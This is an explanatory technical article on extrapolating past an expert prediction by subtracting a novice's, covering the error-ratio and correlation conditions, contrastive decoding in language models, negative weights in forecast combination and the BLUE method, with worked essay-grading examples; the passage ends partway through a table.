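# When the difference between expert and novice predictions points toward truth

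## What an expert-minus-novice contrast is, and what "toward truth" can mean

An expert-minus-novice contrast is the difference between two predictions of the same answer, one from a more reliable source (the expert) and one from a less reliable source (the novice). Machine learning researchers use it to push the expert's prediction further away from the novice's. They hope that the truth differs from the expert's prediction in the same way that the expert's prediction differs from the novice's, so that moving further in that direction gives answers more accurate than the expert's own.

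Suppose an exam board trains a model on essays, some marked by senior graders and the rest by junior graders. Each training example has a labeler tag that shows whether a senior or a junior gave the mark. The model can then predict the mark a senior would probably give a new essay if the tag is "senior", or the mark a junior would probably give if the tag is "junior". The "senior" tag yields at best a good imitation of the seniors, including their mistakes. The board wants better marks than the seniors', but it has no tag for "correct". It can, however, subtract the junior prediction from the senior one.

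Predicting labelers separately is an established practice. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) proposed modelling each labeler individually and then learning how much weight to give each, because merging the labels first loses track of who gave which. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that many later models give every annotator a unique identifier, often a learned embedding (a list of numbers adjusted during training). An identifier is meaningful only when it is linked to the annotator's past answers. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), language models receive an annotator's ID and must produce that annotator's label and explanation, and the setting that gives an ID without any history is used only to measure the models' default behaviour.

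Real labelers differ enough for the tag to matter. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) used Wikipedia comments that 4,048 crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. The workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 0.09 to 1.00. The *REALM* method estimates each annotator's reliability from identities and labels alone, by treating every label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, so the board would not need to know in advance who its experts are.

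Most of this work combines labelers rather than extrapolating past them, and combining them can beat every individual. *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022) compared the predictions for each annotator with those from the central point of all the annotators' embeddings, and no single annotator did better than the central point. But an average always lies between its sources, so if seniors and juniors both mark too generously, no average of the two will be strict enough.

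### The formula for numbers and for probabilities

For a numerical estimate the rule is

extrapolated prediction = expert + λ × (expert − novice)

where λ, the strength, sets how far the prediction goes past the expert. Take an essay whose correct mark is 10. The model predicts 12 for a senior grader and 16 for a junior. The contrast is 12 − 16 = −4. With λ = 0 the prediction stays at 12, with λ = 0.5 it falls to 10, which is exactly right, and with λ = 1 it falls to 8.

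Probabilities need a different scale, since subtracting them directly can give results below zero. The usual rule multiplies and divides instead:

extrapolated probability ∝ (expert probability)^(1 + λ) ÷ (novice probability)^λ

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be renormalised (divided by their total so that they add up to 1). In the next example, the board awards letter grades and the correct grade is B.

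| Grade | Expert | Novice | Expert ÷ novice | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 59% | 0.61 | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| B (correct) | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 70% | 64% | 43% |
| C | 4% | 1% | 4 | 13% | 30% | 55% |

The rule for marks also applies to probabilities once they are converted to log-odds. The log-odds of one answer against another is the logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when the first is more likely. For B against A, the expert's log-odds are log(60/36) = 0.51 and the novice's are log(40/59) = −0.39. The contrast is therefore 0.90, and with λ = 1 the extrapolated value is 0.51 + 0.90 = 1.41. This gives odds of about 4.1 to 1, matching the 70% and 17% in the table.

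### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who writes that the difference between expert and novice "points toward truth" may mean any of the following:

- The contrast has a positive component toward truth. Some part of it, however small, lies in the right direction.
- A small step along the contrast lowers the error.
- Larger and larger steps go on lowering it.

For the essay with marks of 12, 16 and 10, small steps help but large ones do not. At λ = 0.25 the prediction is 11, which halves the expert's error, and at λ = 0.5 the error is zero. At λ = 1 the prediction is 2 marks too low, an error as large as the expert's, and at λ = 2 the prediction is 4, which is as far from the correct mark as the junior's 16. The error after extrapolation is the expert's error plus λ times the contrast, so for any essay with a nonzero contrast, the error eventually grows without limit. For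 numerical estimates, then, the claim about ever larger steps is always false. The remaining question is where to stop, and we could choose 0.5 here only because we knew the correct mark.

With probabilities, the claim can hold only if the correct answer has the highest ratio of expert to novice probability, which is a demanding condition. Every further step then helps, because all the probability moves to the answer with the highest ratio as λ grows. In the table, that answer is C, an incorrect grade that the expert rated at only 4% and the novice at 1%. A moderate step raises the probability of the correct grade from 60% to 70%, but by λ = 3 the most probable grade is C.

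When a prediction is a single number, a small enough step along a contrast with a positive component toward truth always lowers the error. For example, if the contrast points from 12 toward 10 and the truth is also lower than the prediction, a small step down must bring the prediction closer. This is not guaranteed when a prediction has several parts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its list of weights and the correct list. There, the difference between a better and a worse source always has a positive component along the correct weights, but it also has a sideways component, which can lower accuracy more than the forward component raises it.

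A contrast can point "toward truth" in the weakest sense and still make the classifier worse when followed. In an example with two weights, the correct direction is (1, 0), the expert is (0.8, 0.6) and the novice is (0.7, −0.71). The expert misclassifies 20.5% of cases and the novice 25.3%. The contrast is about (0.1, 1.31), which points slightly in the correct direction but mostly in the direction in which the expert already errs. Adding a tenth of it to the expert's weights raises the expert's error rate to 23.4%.

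Geng and colleagues proved that such harm is rare over a limited amount of training when there are very many weights and the sources' errors are unrelated to those of the model being trained. Their experiments with language models include two cases in which training toward better answers and away from worse ones lowered performance. So evidence that a contrast is "directionally correct" is not enough to justify using it.

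### Where the contrast has been used

The best-known version is contrastive decoding, a method for generating text that Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Contrastive decoding runs a large model and a small one from the same family, for example with 13 billion and 125 million parameters, and looks for text that maximises the large model's log-probability minus the small model's.

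They reasoned that the failures of large models, such as repetition and incoherence, are even more common in small ones, so subtracting the small model should remove more of the failures than of the good text. Some of their measurements fit this. When each model always chose the most likely continuation, 71% of four-word sequences were repeats for GPT-2 XL, compared with 40% for the much larger GPT-3. In one example, the large model leans toward repeating "Honolulu" and "Hawaii", which the passage has already mentioned. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the contrast strongly favours it.

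It is less clear how much Li and colleagues meant the difference to establish. In one version of the abstract they wrote that it signals "exactly which texts should be preferred", and another version omits "exactly". Their human raters judged coherence and fluency, and picked contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method. That is good evidence of better prose but only indirect evidence of accuracy.

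The original score uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the limit of the formula above as λ grows without bound. Without a filter, this score can rank very unlikely tokens first. In the same example, the nonsense token "NetMessage" scored higher than every sensible candidate, because the large model's probability of 3 in a billion was still tens of thousands of times the small model's. Li and colleagues therefore discarded every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. When they removed this filter, a standard measure of similarity to human text fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

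O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, restored an adjustable strength and tested the method on problems with right and wrong answers. On grade-school mathematics, a model with 65 billion parameters solved 51.0% of problems with no contrast, 57.7% at λ = 0.25, 56.8% at λ = 0.5 and 44.6% at λ = 1. Three smaller experts all did best at 0.5. As in the essay example, a modest step helped, but a full step made the largest model less accurate than it was with no contrast. On a test of factual recall, however, the same setup lowered the score from 72.2 to 69.9.

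Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to image generators in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. Others have used it to train language models. Geng and colleagues trained one to prefer a weak model's answers over a still weaker model's. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) subtracts a weak model's predictions before preference training from its predictions afterwards, and trains a stronger model on text generated from the difference.

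The contrast is also used in distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, set the student a target beyond the teacher, on the line from a reference model through the teacher, and reported students that outperformed their teachers. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses the method as a baseline, with a strength of 0.25. But Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, found that extrapolating beyond the teacher amplifies the teacher's errors that the student has picked up.

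Anyone comparing these results should check the notation first, because a setting of 1.25 can mean a strength of 1.25 or of 0.25.

| Source | Symbol | Value with no extrapolation | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Lewis | β | 0 | β |
| *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025), on image generators | w | 0 | w |
| Karras and colleagues | w | 1 | w − 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | λ | 1 | their λ − 1 |

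### Three assumptions behind the contrast

Arguments for extrapolating past the expert rely on one or more of three assumptions. A contrast can satisfy one of these assumptions but not another.

One is that the novice makes the expert's errors on a larger scale. This depends partly on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how far the two sources err in the same direction on the same questions. It is the average product of the expert's and novice's errors on each question, divided by the typical (root-mean-square) size of each source's errors, and it lies between −1 and 1. If seniors always mark 2 too high and juniors always mark 4 too high, ρ is 1. An ordinary correlation coefficient would miss this because it first subtracts each source's average error, which here leaves nothing.

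Now suppose the seniors' errors on four essays are +2, +2, −2 and −2, and the juniors' are +4, −4, +4 and −4. The products of their errors cancel, so ρ is 0. The juniors are still clearly worse, but a step of λ = 0.1 moves two marks closer to the truth and two further away, and the average squared error rises from 4 to 5. Squared error falls at first only if, for each mark by which the expert errs, the novice errs on average by more than one mark in the same direction. An error that both sources share equally drops out of the subtraction, so no value of λ can correct it.

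A different assumption is that the probability of the right answer never falls as sources get better. This does not require their errors to be copies of one another. The assumption fails on questions where a little knowledge misleads, such as how to grade an essay whose unusual argument a junior grader accepts and a senior grader wrongly marks down. The contrast then points away from the truth, and extrapolating makes the senior grader's mistake larger.

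Steady improvement with skill shows which direction to move, but not how far. To determine the distance, users of the log-probability formula also assume that log-probabilities change linearly with skill. If they do, λ = 1 gives the answers of a source as far above the expert as the expert is above the novice. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for language models, with the logarithm of model size in place of skill. It also describes cases where the relationship isn't linear and the formula ranks a rarer answer above the most obvious one.

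## First check: is the novice's error a larger copy of the expert's?

For numerical predictions, extrapolating past the expert works best when the novice makes the expert's mistakes on a larger scale. If the novice's errors are an exact larger copy of the expert's, extrapolating by the right amount removes the expert's error. Real errors match only partly, so the benefit depends on how closely the novice's errors follow the expert's.

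### An exact copy

Write e for the expert's error on a question, meaning the expert's prediction minus the truth, and suppose that the novice's error is always k × e. The truth cancels out of the contrast, which leaves e − ke. The error after extrapolation is therefore

e + λ(e − ke) = e × (1 − λ(k − 1))

The error of the extrapolated prediction is zero at λ = 1/(k − 1). At twice that strength, it is as large as the expert's error but in the opposite direction. Beyond that point, the extrapolated prediction is worse than the expert's. In the earlier essay example, the errors were 2 and 6, so k was 3, which is why λ = 0.5 gave exactly the right mark.

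The same λ works for every essay, whether the graders were too generous or too strict, and whether by 1 mark or by 5, so the exam board needs to know only k. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023), a study of economic forecasts, explains this geometrically. If the novice's errors are exactly k times the expert's, a plot of the novice's predictions of some quantity against the expert's is a straight line with slope k. This line crosses the diagonal, where the two predictions are equal, at the truth. Extrapolating means following the line to that crossing.

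The closer the novice is to the expert, the further away that point lies:

| Error ratio k | Best λ | λ beyond which the result is worse than the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The longer the step, the more a mistake about k matters. A board that believes k is 1.1 will choose λ = 10. If k is really 1.2, the board gains nothing, and if it is 1.3, the error doubles. But a board that believes k is 3 when it is really 3.1 still removes 95% of the error.

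### Several mistakes, each with its own ratio

A grader's error usually has more than one cause, and juniors may not exaggerate them all equally. The formula above then applies to each part of the error separately, with that part's own ratio. The invented example below gives typical sizes in marks, and a minus sign means the error has changed direction. The parts are unrelated from essay to essay, so their squares add up to the total squared error.

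| Source of error | Expert | Novice | Ratio | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Favouring long essays | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| A flaw in the marking guide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Favouring an academic tone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Misreading bad handwriting | 0 | 1 | none | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total squared error | 7 | 43.25 | | 4.6 | 4.8 | 13.3 |

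Parts of the error with a ratio above 1 shrink at first as λ grows. Juniors and seniors share the error caused by the flaw in the marking guide, so its ratio is exactly 1 and no value of λ changes it. The seniors have a stronger taste for an academic tone, so extrapolating makes that error worse. Only the juniors mark essays down for bad handwriting, but extrapolating reverses the sign of this error, so those essays now receive too many marks.

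Even the two parts of the error that shrink reach zero at different values of λ. The bias toward long essays vanishes at λ = 0.25. By 0.5 it has reversed and is as large as it was originally, while half of the leniency remains. At λ = 1 the leniency is gone, but the extrapolated marks penalise long essays three times as strongly as the seniors favoured them. The board therefore has to compromise, and in this example the total squared error is lowest, at about 4.4, when λ = 0.35.

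### Errors that are only partly related

The board will rarely be able to list the parts of an error like this. Fortunately, the average squared error depends on only two summary numbers, the error ratio k and the error correlation ρ. Choose units in which the expert's average squared error is 1. The novice's is then k², and the average product of their errors is ρk. The extrapolated error on each question is (1 + λ) times the expert's error minus λ times the novice's. Squaring this and averaging over questions gives the squared error relative to the expert's:

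(1 + λ)² + λ²k² − 2λ(1 + λ)ρk

Collecting the powers of λ makes the formula easier to read:

1 − 2λ(ρk − 1) + λ²(1 + k² − 2ρk)

When λ is small, the last term is negligible, and the squared error falls only if ρk exceeds 1. This product is the error slope, the novice's average error for each unit of the expert's error. In the table of mistakes, the slope is 2.07, which is the average ratio of the novice's error to the expert's, weighted by the square of the expert's error.

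The bracket in the last term is the average squared size of the contrast. It is positive whenever the two sources differ at all, so a large enough λ always does harm. The lowest point of the curve is at

best λ = (ρk − 1) ÷ (1 + k² − 2ρk)

and the squared error that remains there, as a fraction of the expert's, is

k²(1 − ρ²) ÷ (1 + k² − 2ρk)

At twice the best λ the gain has disappeared. With a novice whose typical error is twice the expert's, the results are as follows.

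| ρ | Error slope ρk | Best λ | Squared error at best λ | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 3.25 | 8 |

The benefit drops quickly as the correlation between the two errors falls. At a correlation of 0.9, more than half of the squared error remains, and the typical error falls by only about a quarter. At 0.5, no step in either direction helps.

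At ρ = 0 the best λ is negative. With λ = −0.2, the rule becomes expert − 0.2 × (expert − novice), or 0.8 × expert + 0.2 × novice, which is an ordinary weighted average. When the two sources err independently, averaging partly cancels their mistakes, so the prediction should move toward the novice. On the previous section's four essays with unrelated errors, moving away from the juniors made the predictions worse, but giving them a weight of 0.2 lowers the average squared error from 4 to 3.2.

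### Bigger mistakes or just noisier ones?

Any novice's error can be split into a multiple of the expert's error plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The multiple is the error slope. If we write a for the slope and s² for the average square of the remainder, in the same units, the best strength becomes

best λ = (a − 1) ÷ ((a − 1)² + s²)

With no remainder, the best step is 1/(a − 1), the same as for an exact copy. A remainder makes the best step shorter, and if the slope a is 1 or less, there is no reason to extrapolate.

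A slope of exactly 1 can easily arise. Suppose a junior grader applies the same standards as a senior, with the same blind spots, but works less carefully. The junior's error is then the senior's error plus random slips, so the contrast between them is pure noise. Radchenko and colleagues point out in a footnote that such a forecast deserves no weight, positive or negative, because it holds no new information. This is true even when the novice is clearly worse than the expert and their errors are strongly correlated. For example, if the novice's typical error is 1.25 times the expert's, the correlation is 0.8.

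So a contrast is justified only if the novice exaggerates the expert's mistakes, and carelessness alone does not produce that pattern. A gap in accuracy or a high correlation is not enough.

Averaging over many novices helps when the slope is above 1. For juniors with k = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the slope is 1.8 and the remainder has an average square of 0.76. If the remainders are independent across juniors, averaging four juniors keeps the slope at 1.8 but cuts the average square to 0.19. The best λ then rises from 0.57 to 0.96, and the remaining squared error falls from 54% of the expert's to 23%. A model that predicts the average junior mark for an essay gets some of this benefit. But if the slope is 1, averaging only brings the juniors closer to the seniors, and the contrast shrinks toward zero.

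### The same rule in forecasting and physics

The condition that ρk must exceed 1 is an old result in a different notation. The extrapolated prediction is (1 + λ) × expert − λ × novice, a combination whose weights add up to 1 and in which the novice's weight is negative. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the error variance when combining a pair of forecasts, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, recount. If σ₁ is the typical error of the better forecast and σ₂ that of the worse one, the weight on the worse forecast is

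(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Dividing the top and bottom by σ₁² gives (1 − ρk) ÷ (1 + k² − 2ρk), which is the best λ with its sign reversed. The weight becomes negative when ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, that is, when ρk exceeds 1. For negative weights, Radchenko and colleagues rewrite the combination as the better forecast plus a multiple of the difference (better minus worse), which is the expert-minus-novice contrast.

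Bates and Granger assume that neither forecast is systematically too high or too low. Radchenko and colleagues also cover forecasts with predictable errors. Their formula includes the product of the two forecasts' predictable errors, so a negative weight becomes more likely when both err in the same direction. They consider this the most natural explanation of negative weights in practice. The ρ used here already includes such errors.

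Physicists use the same formula, which they call best linear unbiased estimation (BLUE). It gives the weighted combination with the smallest variance among those that introduce no systematic error. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) gives the weights and the remaining variance for two measurements, and both match the expressions above.

*Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) gives an example with a negative weight. One measurement is 99 ± 4, the other is 101 ± 8, and their errors have a correlation of 0.875. k is 2 and the error slope is 1.75, so the best λ is 0.5. The combined value is 1.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 101 = 98, with an uncertainty of 3.16. The best estimate is lower than both measurements because the less precise one is higher.

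Splitting the error into two parts explains the gain. The better measurement's variance is 16. Of this, 10 comes from an error that both measurements share equally, and 6 comes from an error that is three times as large in the worse measurement. The exact-copy rule with a ratio of 3 gives λ = 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5, which removes the second error. The shared error remains, with a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16.

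A poor measurement can be more useful when its errors resemble those of the better measurement. With these two uncertainties, the best combination has a variance of 12.8 if the errors are independent. As the correlation ρ rises, the variance increases to 16 at ρ = 0.5, where the worse measurement contributes nothing. It then falls to 10 at ρ = 0.875 and zero at ρ = 1.

### Why forecasters usually avoid negative weights

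The gains at high correlation depend on knowing the correlation accurately. Suppose someone combining 99 ± 4 with 101 ± 8 assumes a correlation of 1 when it is really 0.875. The formula gives λ = 1 and an uncertainty of zero, but the combined value of 97 actually has an uncertainty of 4, the same as the better measurement alone. Valassi and Chierici warn, as does Lista, that assuming full correlation, which sounds cautious, can make a result look much more certain than it is.

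The best λ is most sensitive to the correlation when expert and novice are about equally good. With k = 1.2, the best λ is 0.29 at a correlation of 0.90, 0.88 at 0.95 and 2.9 at 0.99. Using 2.9 when the correlation is really 0.95 raises the squared error to 1.56 times the expert's. If the two sources are too close to tell which is better, even the sign of the best λ is uncertain.

In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined predictions of growth in US gross national product from four econometric models: Wharton, Chase, DRI and BEA. The models' errors had pairwise correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. They estimated the weights from past errors, and some were negative. In one extreme example, which used only five past observations, the forecasts were 8.5, 7.4, 3.3 and 7.6. DRI, at 3.3, was weighted 3.4, as if it were the expert, and Wharton, at 8.5, was weighted −2.4,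 as if it were the novice. The combined forecast was −9.0, and actual growth was 6.8.

With 20 past observations, the estimated weights did less badly but still poorly. Replacing them with a simple average of the four forecasts lowered the squared error by 17.6% on average. Keeping the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts lowered the error by only 6.9%.

The possible gain was also very small. For nominal growth four quarters ahead, Wharton's mean squared error was 63.9 and DRI's was 44.7, which makes k about 1.2, and their errors had a correlation of 0.88. With these figures, the formula gives an error slope of 1.05. The best λ, about 0.16, would lower DRI's squared error by less than 1%. Combining all four models with the weights that Clemen and Winkler estimated gave a squared error of 76.5 on this task, far worse than DRI alone.

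Later work traces the problem to estimating the weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, set out to explain why estimated "optimal" weights so often do badly. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* also names unstable weights as an important factor. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, express the effect of estimating the weight as an extra term in the variance of the combined forecast, equal to the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. As ρ approaches 1, the variance of the estimated weight grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ²). The high correlations that make extrapolation attractive therefore also make it hard to estimate how far to extrapolate.

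Bates and Granger suggested ignoring correlations and weighting each forecast by its past accuracy, which never produces a negative weight. According to Wang and colleagues, later studies with more forecasts and more time series supported that advice. A common alternative is to estimate the weights but forbid negative ones. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) shows that forbidding negative weights is equivalent to shrinking the estimated covariances between forecasts before calculating the weights.

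The safer methods also have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues combined electricity load forecasts that were all trained on provisional figures, then judged them against the final ones. The forecasts shared a bias that no combination with non-negative weights could remove. Radchenko and colleagues tested different lower limits on the weights, using the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, and found that a limit of zero was often not the best. Relaxing it even slightly could improve forecasts by more than 10%. That supports modest negative weights in some settings, but not the large ones the formula gives when k is near 1.

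An exam board may be in a better position than these economic forecasters, who had a few dozen quarters of data and four models of similar quality. A board could have correct marks for thousands of essays and a wide gap in skill between senior and junior markers. It would still have to estimate the error slope, which the section on testing the assumptions covers.

### A language-model method built on this argument

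*EpiCoDe* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the scaled-error argument to language models trained on little data for a task. It assumes that each model's score for a possible next token is an ideal model's score plus a random error with mean zero. The error's standard deviation is ε for the expert and kε for the novice, with k above 1.

Tao and colleagues consider two extremes. For errors that match perfectly, they give (1 − λ(k − 1))ε as the lower bound on the "variance" of the extrapolated score's error. This is the exact-copy formula, but it gives the standard deviation, which must be squared to get the variance. It also holds only up to λ = 1/(k − 1), because beyond that the expression is negative and the error grows again. For independent errors, the variance is ((1 + λ)² + λ²k²)ε², which is the general formula with ρ = 0 and is always larger than the expert's. Their analysis has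 no formula for the cases in between, where extrapolation can reduce the expert's error only if ρk > 1.

A larger k helps only up to a point, although they also state that it helps by lowering the bound. If the novice's error is exactly k times the expert's, then at λ = 0.5 the extrapolated prediction has zero error at k = 3 and a larger error than the expert's once k is above 5.

The method starts by training a model on the task twice through the data and saving a copy after the first pass. It then extrapolates the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

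extrapolated weights = final weights + μ × (final weights − earlier weights)

This extrapolated model becomes the expert. For the novice, Tao and colleagues considered the original model, the copy from the first pass and the final trained model. They chose the final model because it is closest to the expert and should make the most similar mistakes. In the terms used here, they accepted a k near 1 to get a ρ near 1. Whether that helps depends on the exact values of k and ρ. A novice with k = 1.2 and ρ = 0.98 has an error slope of 1.18 and allows a gain, while one with k = 2 and ρ = 0.5 has a slope of 1 and allows none.

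The experiments covered four models on Chinese legal questions, grade-school mathematics and logical reasoning, with the training repeated ten times for each. "Plain contrast" in the table uses the final model as the expert and the copy from the first pass as the novice, without extrapolating any weights. The entries are percentage-point changes in accuracy relative to the final trained model.

| Model | Plain contrast: law | Maths | Logic | EpiCoDe: law | Maths | Logic |
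|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-7B | +0.51 | −0.41 | +1.24 | +0.73 | +0.53 | +1.83 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.88 | −0.26 | +0.74 | +1.04 | +1.71 | +1.19 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.88 | +1.50 | +0.76 | +1.22 | +1.59 | +1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.25 | +4.68 | +3.17 | +1.66 | +5.86 | +4.03 |

Plain contrast lowered the average mathematics score of two models and helped each in only four of ten runs. EpiCoDe raised every average and improved on the trained model in 117 of 120 runs. Most of the gains are small, however, and part of them comes from extrapolating the weights. On logic, extrapolation alone accounted for 1.67 of the 1.83 points Deepseek-7B gained.

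Several results fit the scaled-error account. Accuracy on the logic task rose and then fell as λ increased. For Qwen2-7B, it peaked at λ = 0.2 and was below its starting point by λ = 1. On the legal questions, both methods helped most on the third that drew the longest answers and hardly at all on the third that drew the shortest. If contrast removes a fixed share of the error, the gain should be greatest where the error is largest, but harder questions also leave more room for any kind of improvement.

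The result for Llama-3.2-3B fits less well. On logic, extrapolating the weights gave 55.1%, and adding the contrast with λ = 0.8 raised this to 57.3%. The novice here is the model from which the expert was extrapolated, so if scores change smoothly with the weights, adding this contrast should have almost the same effect as multiplying μ by 1.8. But larger values of μ did not bring such a gain. Tao and colleagues report about 55.1% both for μ between 0.001 and 0.008 and for μ between 0.01 and 0.08. Something other than removing a scaled error probably contributed, perhaps the filter that accompanies the contrast and blocks unlikely tokens.

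The choice of novice mattered a lot. With the original, untrained model as novice, accuracy often fell below that of the final trained model, especially in mathematics. With the copy from the first pass, the contrast often added little beyond extrapolating the weights alone. Tao and colleagues also tried a smaller novice trained on the same data, subtracting Qwen2-1.5B from the extrapolated Qwen2-7B. This raised the legal score by 0.57 points and the logic score by 1.24, but lowered the mathematics score by 7.73. When they used the extrapolated version of the small model instead, mathematics accuracy in two runs fell from about 57% to about 16%.

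Tao and colleagues attribute these failures to mistakes that no longer match. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from accuracy and did not measure k or ρ. The formulas also describe the size of errors in numerical scores, and reducing a score's error does not necessarily correct a wrong answer.

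## Cases in which experts and novices fail in unrelated ways

Many questions have discrete answers, such as an essay's letter grade or a patient's diagnosis. Errors on these questions have no size, so the error slope cannot be used to determine whether a contrast will help. The contrast helps if it corrects more of the expert's answers than it makes wrong. When experts and novices fail for different reasons, it can easily make more answers wrong than it corrects.

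### When the contrast changes an answer

Let L be a source's log-odds of the right answer over its main rival, the wrong answer most likely to beat it, so that L is negative when the source prefers the rival. The earlier rule becomes:

extrapolated L = L(expert) + λ × (L(expert) − L(novice))

Suppose the expert is wrong, so that L(expert) is negative. Extrapolation can lift it above zero only if L(novice) is lower still, which means that the novice prefers the same wrong answer more strongly. Now suppose the expert is right. Extrapolation can push L below zero only if L(novice) is higher than L(expert), so the novice must prefer the right answer more strongly than the expert does. Setting the extrapolated L to zero gives the strength at which the answer changes, and the result is the same in both cases:

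λ = 1 ÷ (r − 1), where r = L(novice) ÷ L(expert)

The contrast overturns the expert's choice between two answers only when the novice makes the same choice with more confidence. This corrects the expert if the shared choice was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. The formula matches the one for errors that are exact copies, except that a larger λ cannot overshoot and change the answer back.

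At λ = 1, the answer changes if r is above 2, meaning that the novice's odds exceed the square of the expert's. If the expert favors an answer 60% to 40%, its odds are 1.5 to 1, and a novice with odds above 2.25 to 1 (about 69%) will change the answer. If the expert favors it 90% to 10%, the novice needs odds above 81 to 1 (nearly 99%). Most changes therefore occur when the expert's odds are close to even.

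If the expert is wrong and the novice is right, as with the essay whose unusual argument only the junior grader accepts, no amount of amplifying the difference between their predictions will correct the answer.

With more than two possible answers, the right one has to rank above all the others. A third answer can overtake the first two, as grade C did in the earlier table.

### Five patterns of error

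The next table applies these conditions at λ = 1. Each pair of figures gives the probability of the right answer, then that of its main rival. The two may add up to less than 1 because other answers are possible.

| Pattern | Expert | Novice | Expert's odds of right over wrong | Odds at λ = 1 | Answer changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up error | 0.4/0.5 | 0.1/0.7 | 0.8 | 4.5 | λ = 0.13 |
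| Expert-only error | 0.4/0.5 | 0.25/0.25 | 0.8 | 0.64 | never |
| Shared error | 0.3/0.6 | 0.3/0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never |
| Novice right by a simple rule | 0.5/0.4 | 0.6/0.1 | 1.25 | 0.26 | λ = 0.14 |
| Independent slips: both slip | 0.4/0.6 | 0.2/0.8 | 0.67 | 1.8 | λ = 0.41 |
| Independent slips: neither slips | 0.6/0.4 | 0.8/0.2 | 1.5 | 0.56 | λ = 0.41 |

The contrast is meant for scaled-up errors, in which novices make the same mistake as experts but to a greater degree. For example, senior graders slightly prefer an A for a long essay that deserves a B, and junior graders prefer the A more strongly because length impresses them more. Subtracting the juniors' preferences from the seniors' reveals the bias and puts B well ahead.

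An expert-only error might come from a mistaken doctrine that the seniors learned in training and the juniors never heard of. The juniors have no opinion, so they spread their guesses evenly over four grades. Taking the difference between their predictions amplifies the seniors' error, because the doctrine is what separates the two groups. An error that both groups share cancels out, as it does with marks.

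A simple rule can serve a novice well. Suppose an essay should fail because it answers the wrong question. Junior graders apply that rule and confidently fail it, while senior graders see merit in the argument and only just fail it. Contrasting the two groups' predictions counts the juniors' confidence as evidence against failing the essay, so the essay passes.

When experts and novices make unrelated errors, the contrast between their predictions corrects some of the experts' answers and makes others wrong. Suppose that on 100 close calls, the experts get 40 wrong and the novices, who are overconfident, get 50 wrong, with no connection between the two sets of errors. The contrast corrects the 20 answers that both groups get wrong, but it also makes wrong the 30 that both get right. The experts' score therefore falls from 60 to 50, no better than tossing a coin.

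### A good expert, a weak novice and a lower score

Together, these patterns can make subtracting a novice's predictions from an expert's lower the expert's score, even when the expert is clearly better. In the invented test below, the expert answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the novice answers 60. On 8 questions, the novice rates all four answers equally likely, so it guesses and gets 2 right.

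| Questions | Expert | Novice | Expert's answer | Novice's answer | Answer at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.9/0.05 | 0.7/0.2 | right | right | right |
| 22 | 0.7/0.2 | 0.3/0.5 | right | wrong | right |
| 10 | 0.5/0.4 | 0.6/0.1 | right | right | wrong |
| 6 | 0.4/0.5 | 0.1/0.7 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 8 | 0.4/0.5 | 0.25/0.25 | wrong | 2 right | wrong |
| 6 | 0.3/0.6 | 0.3/0.6 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

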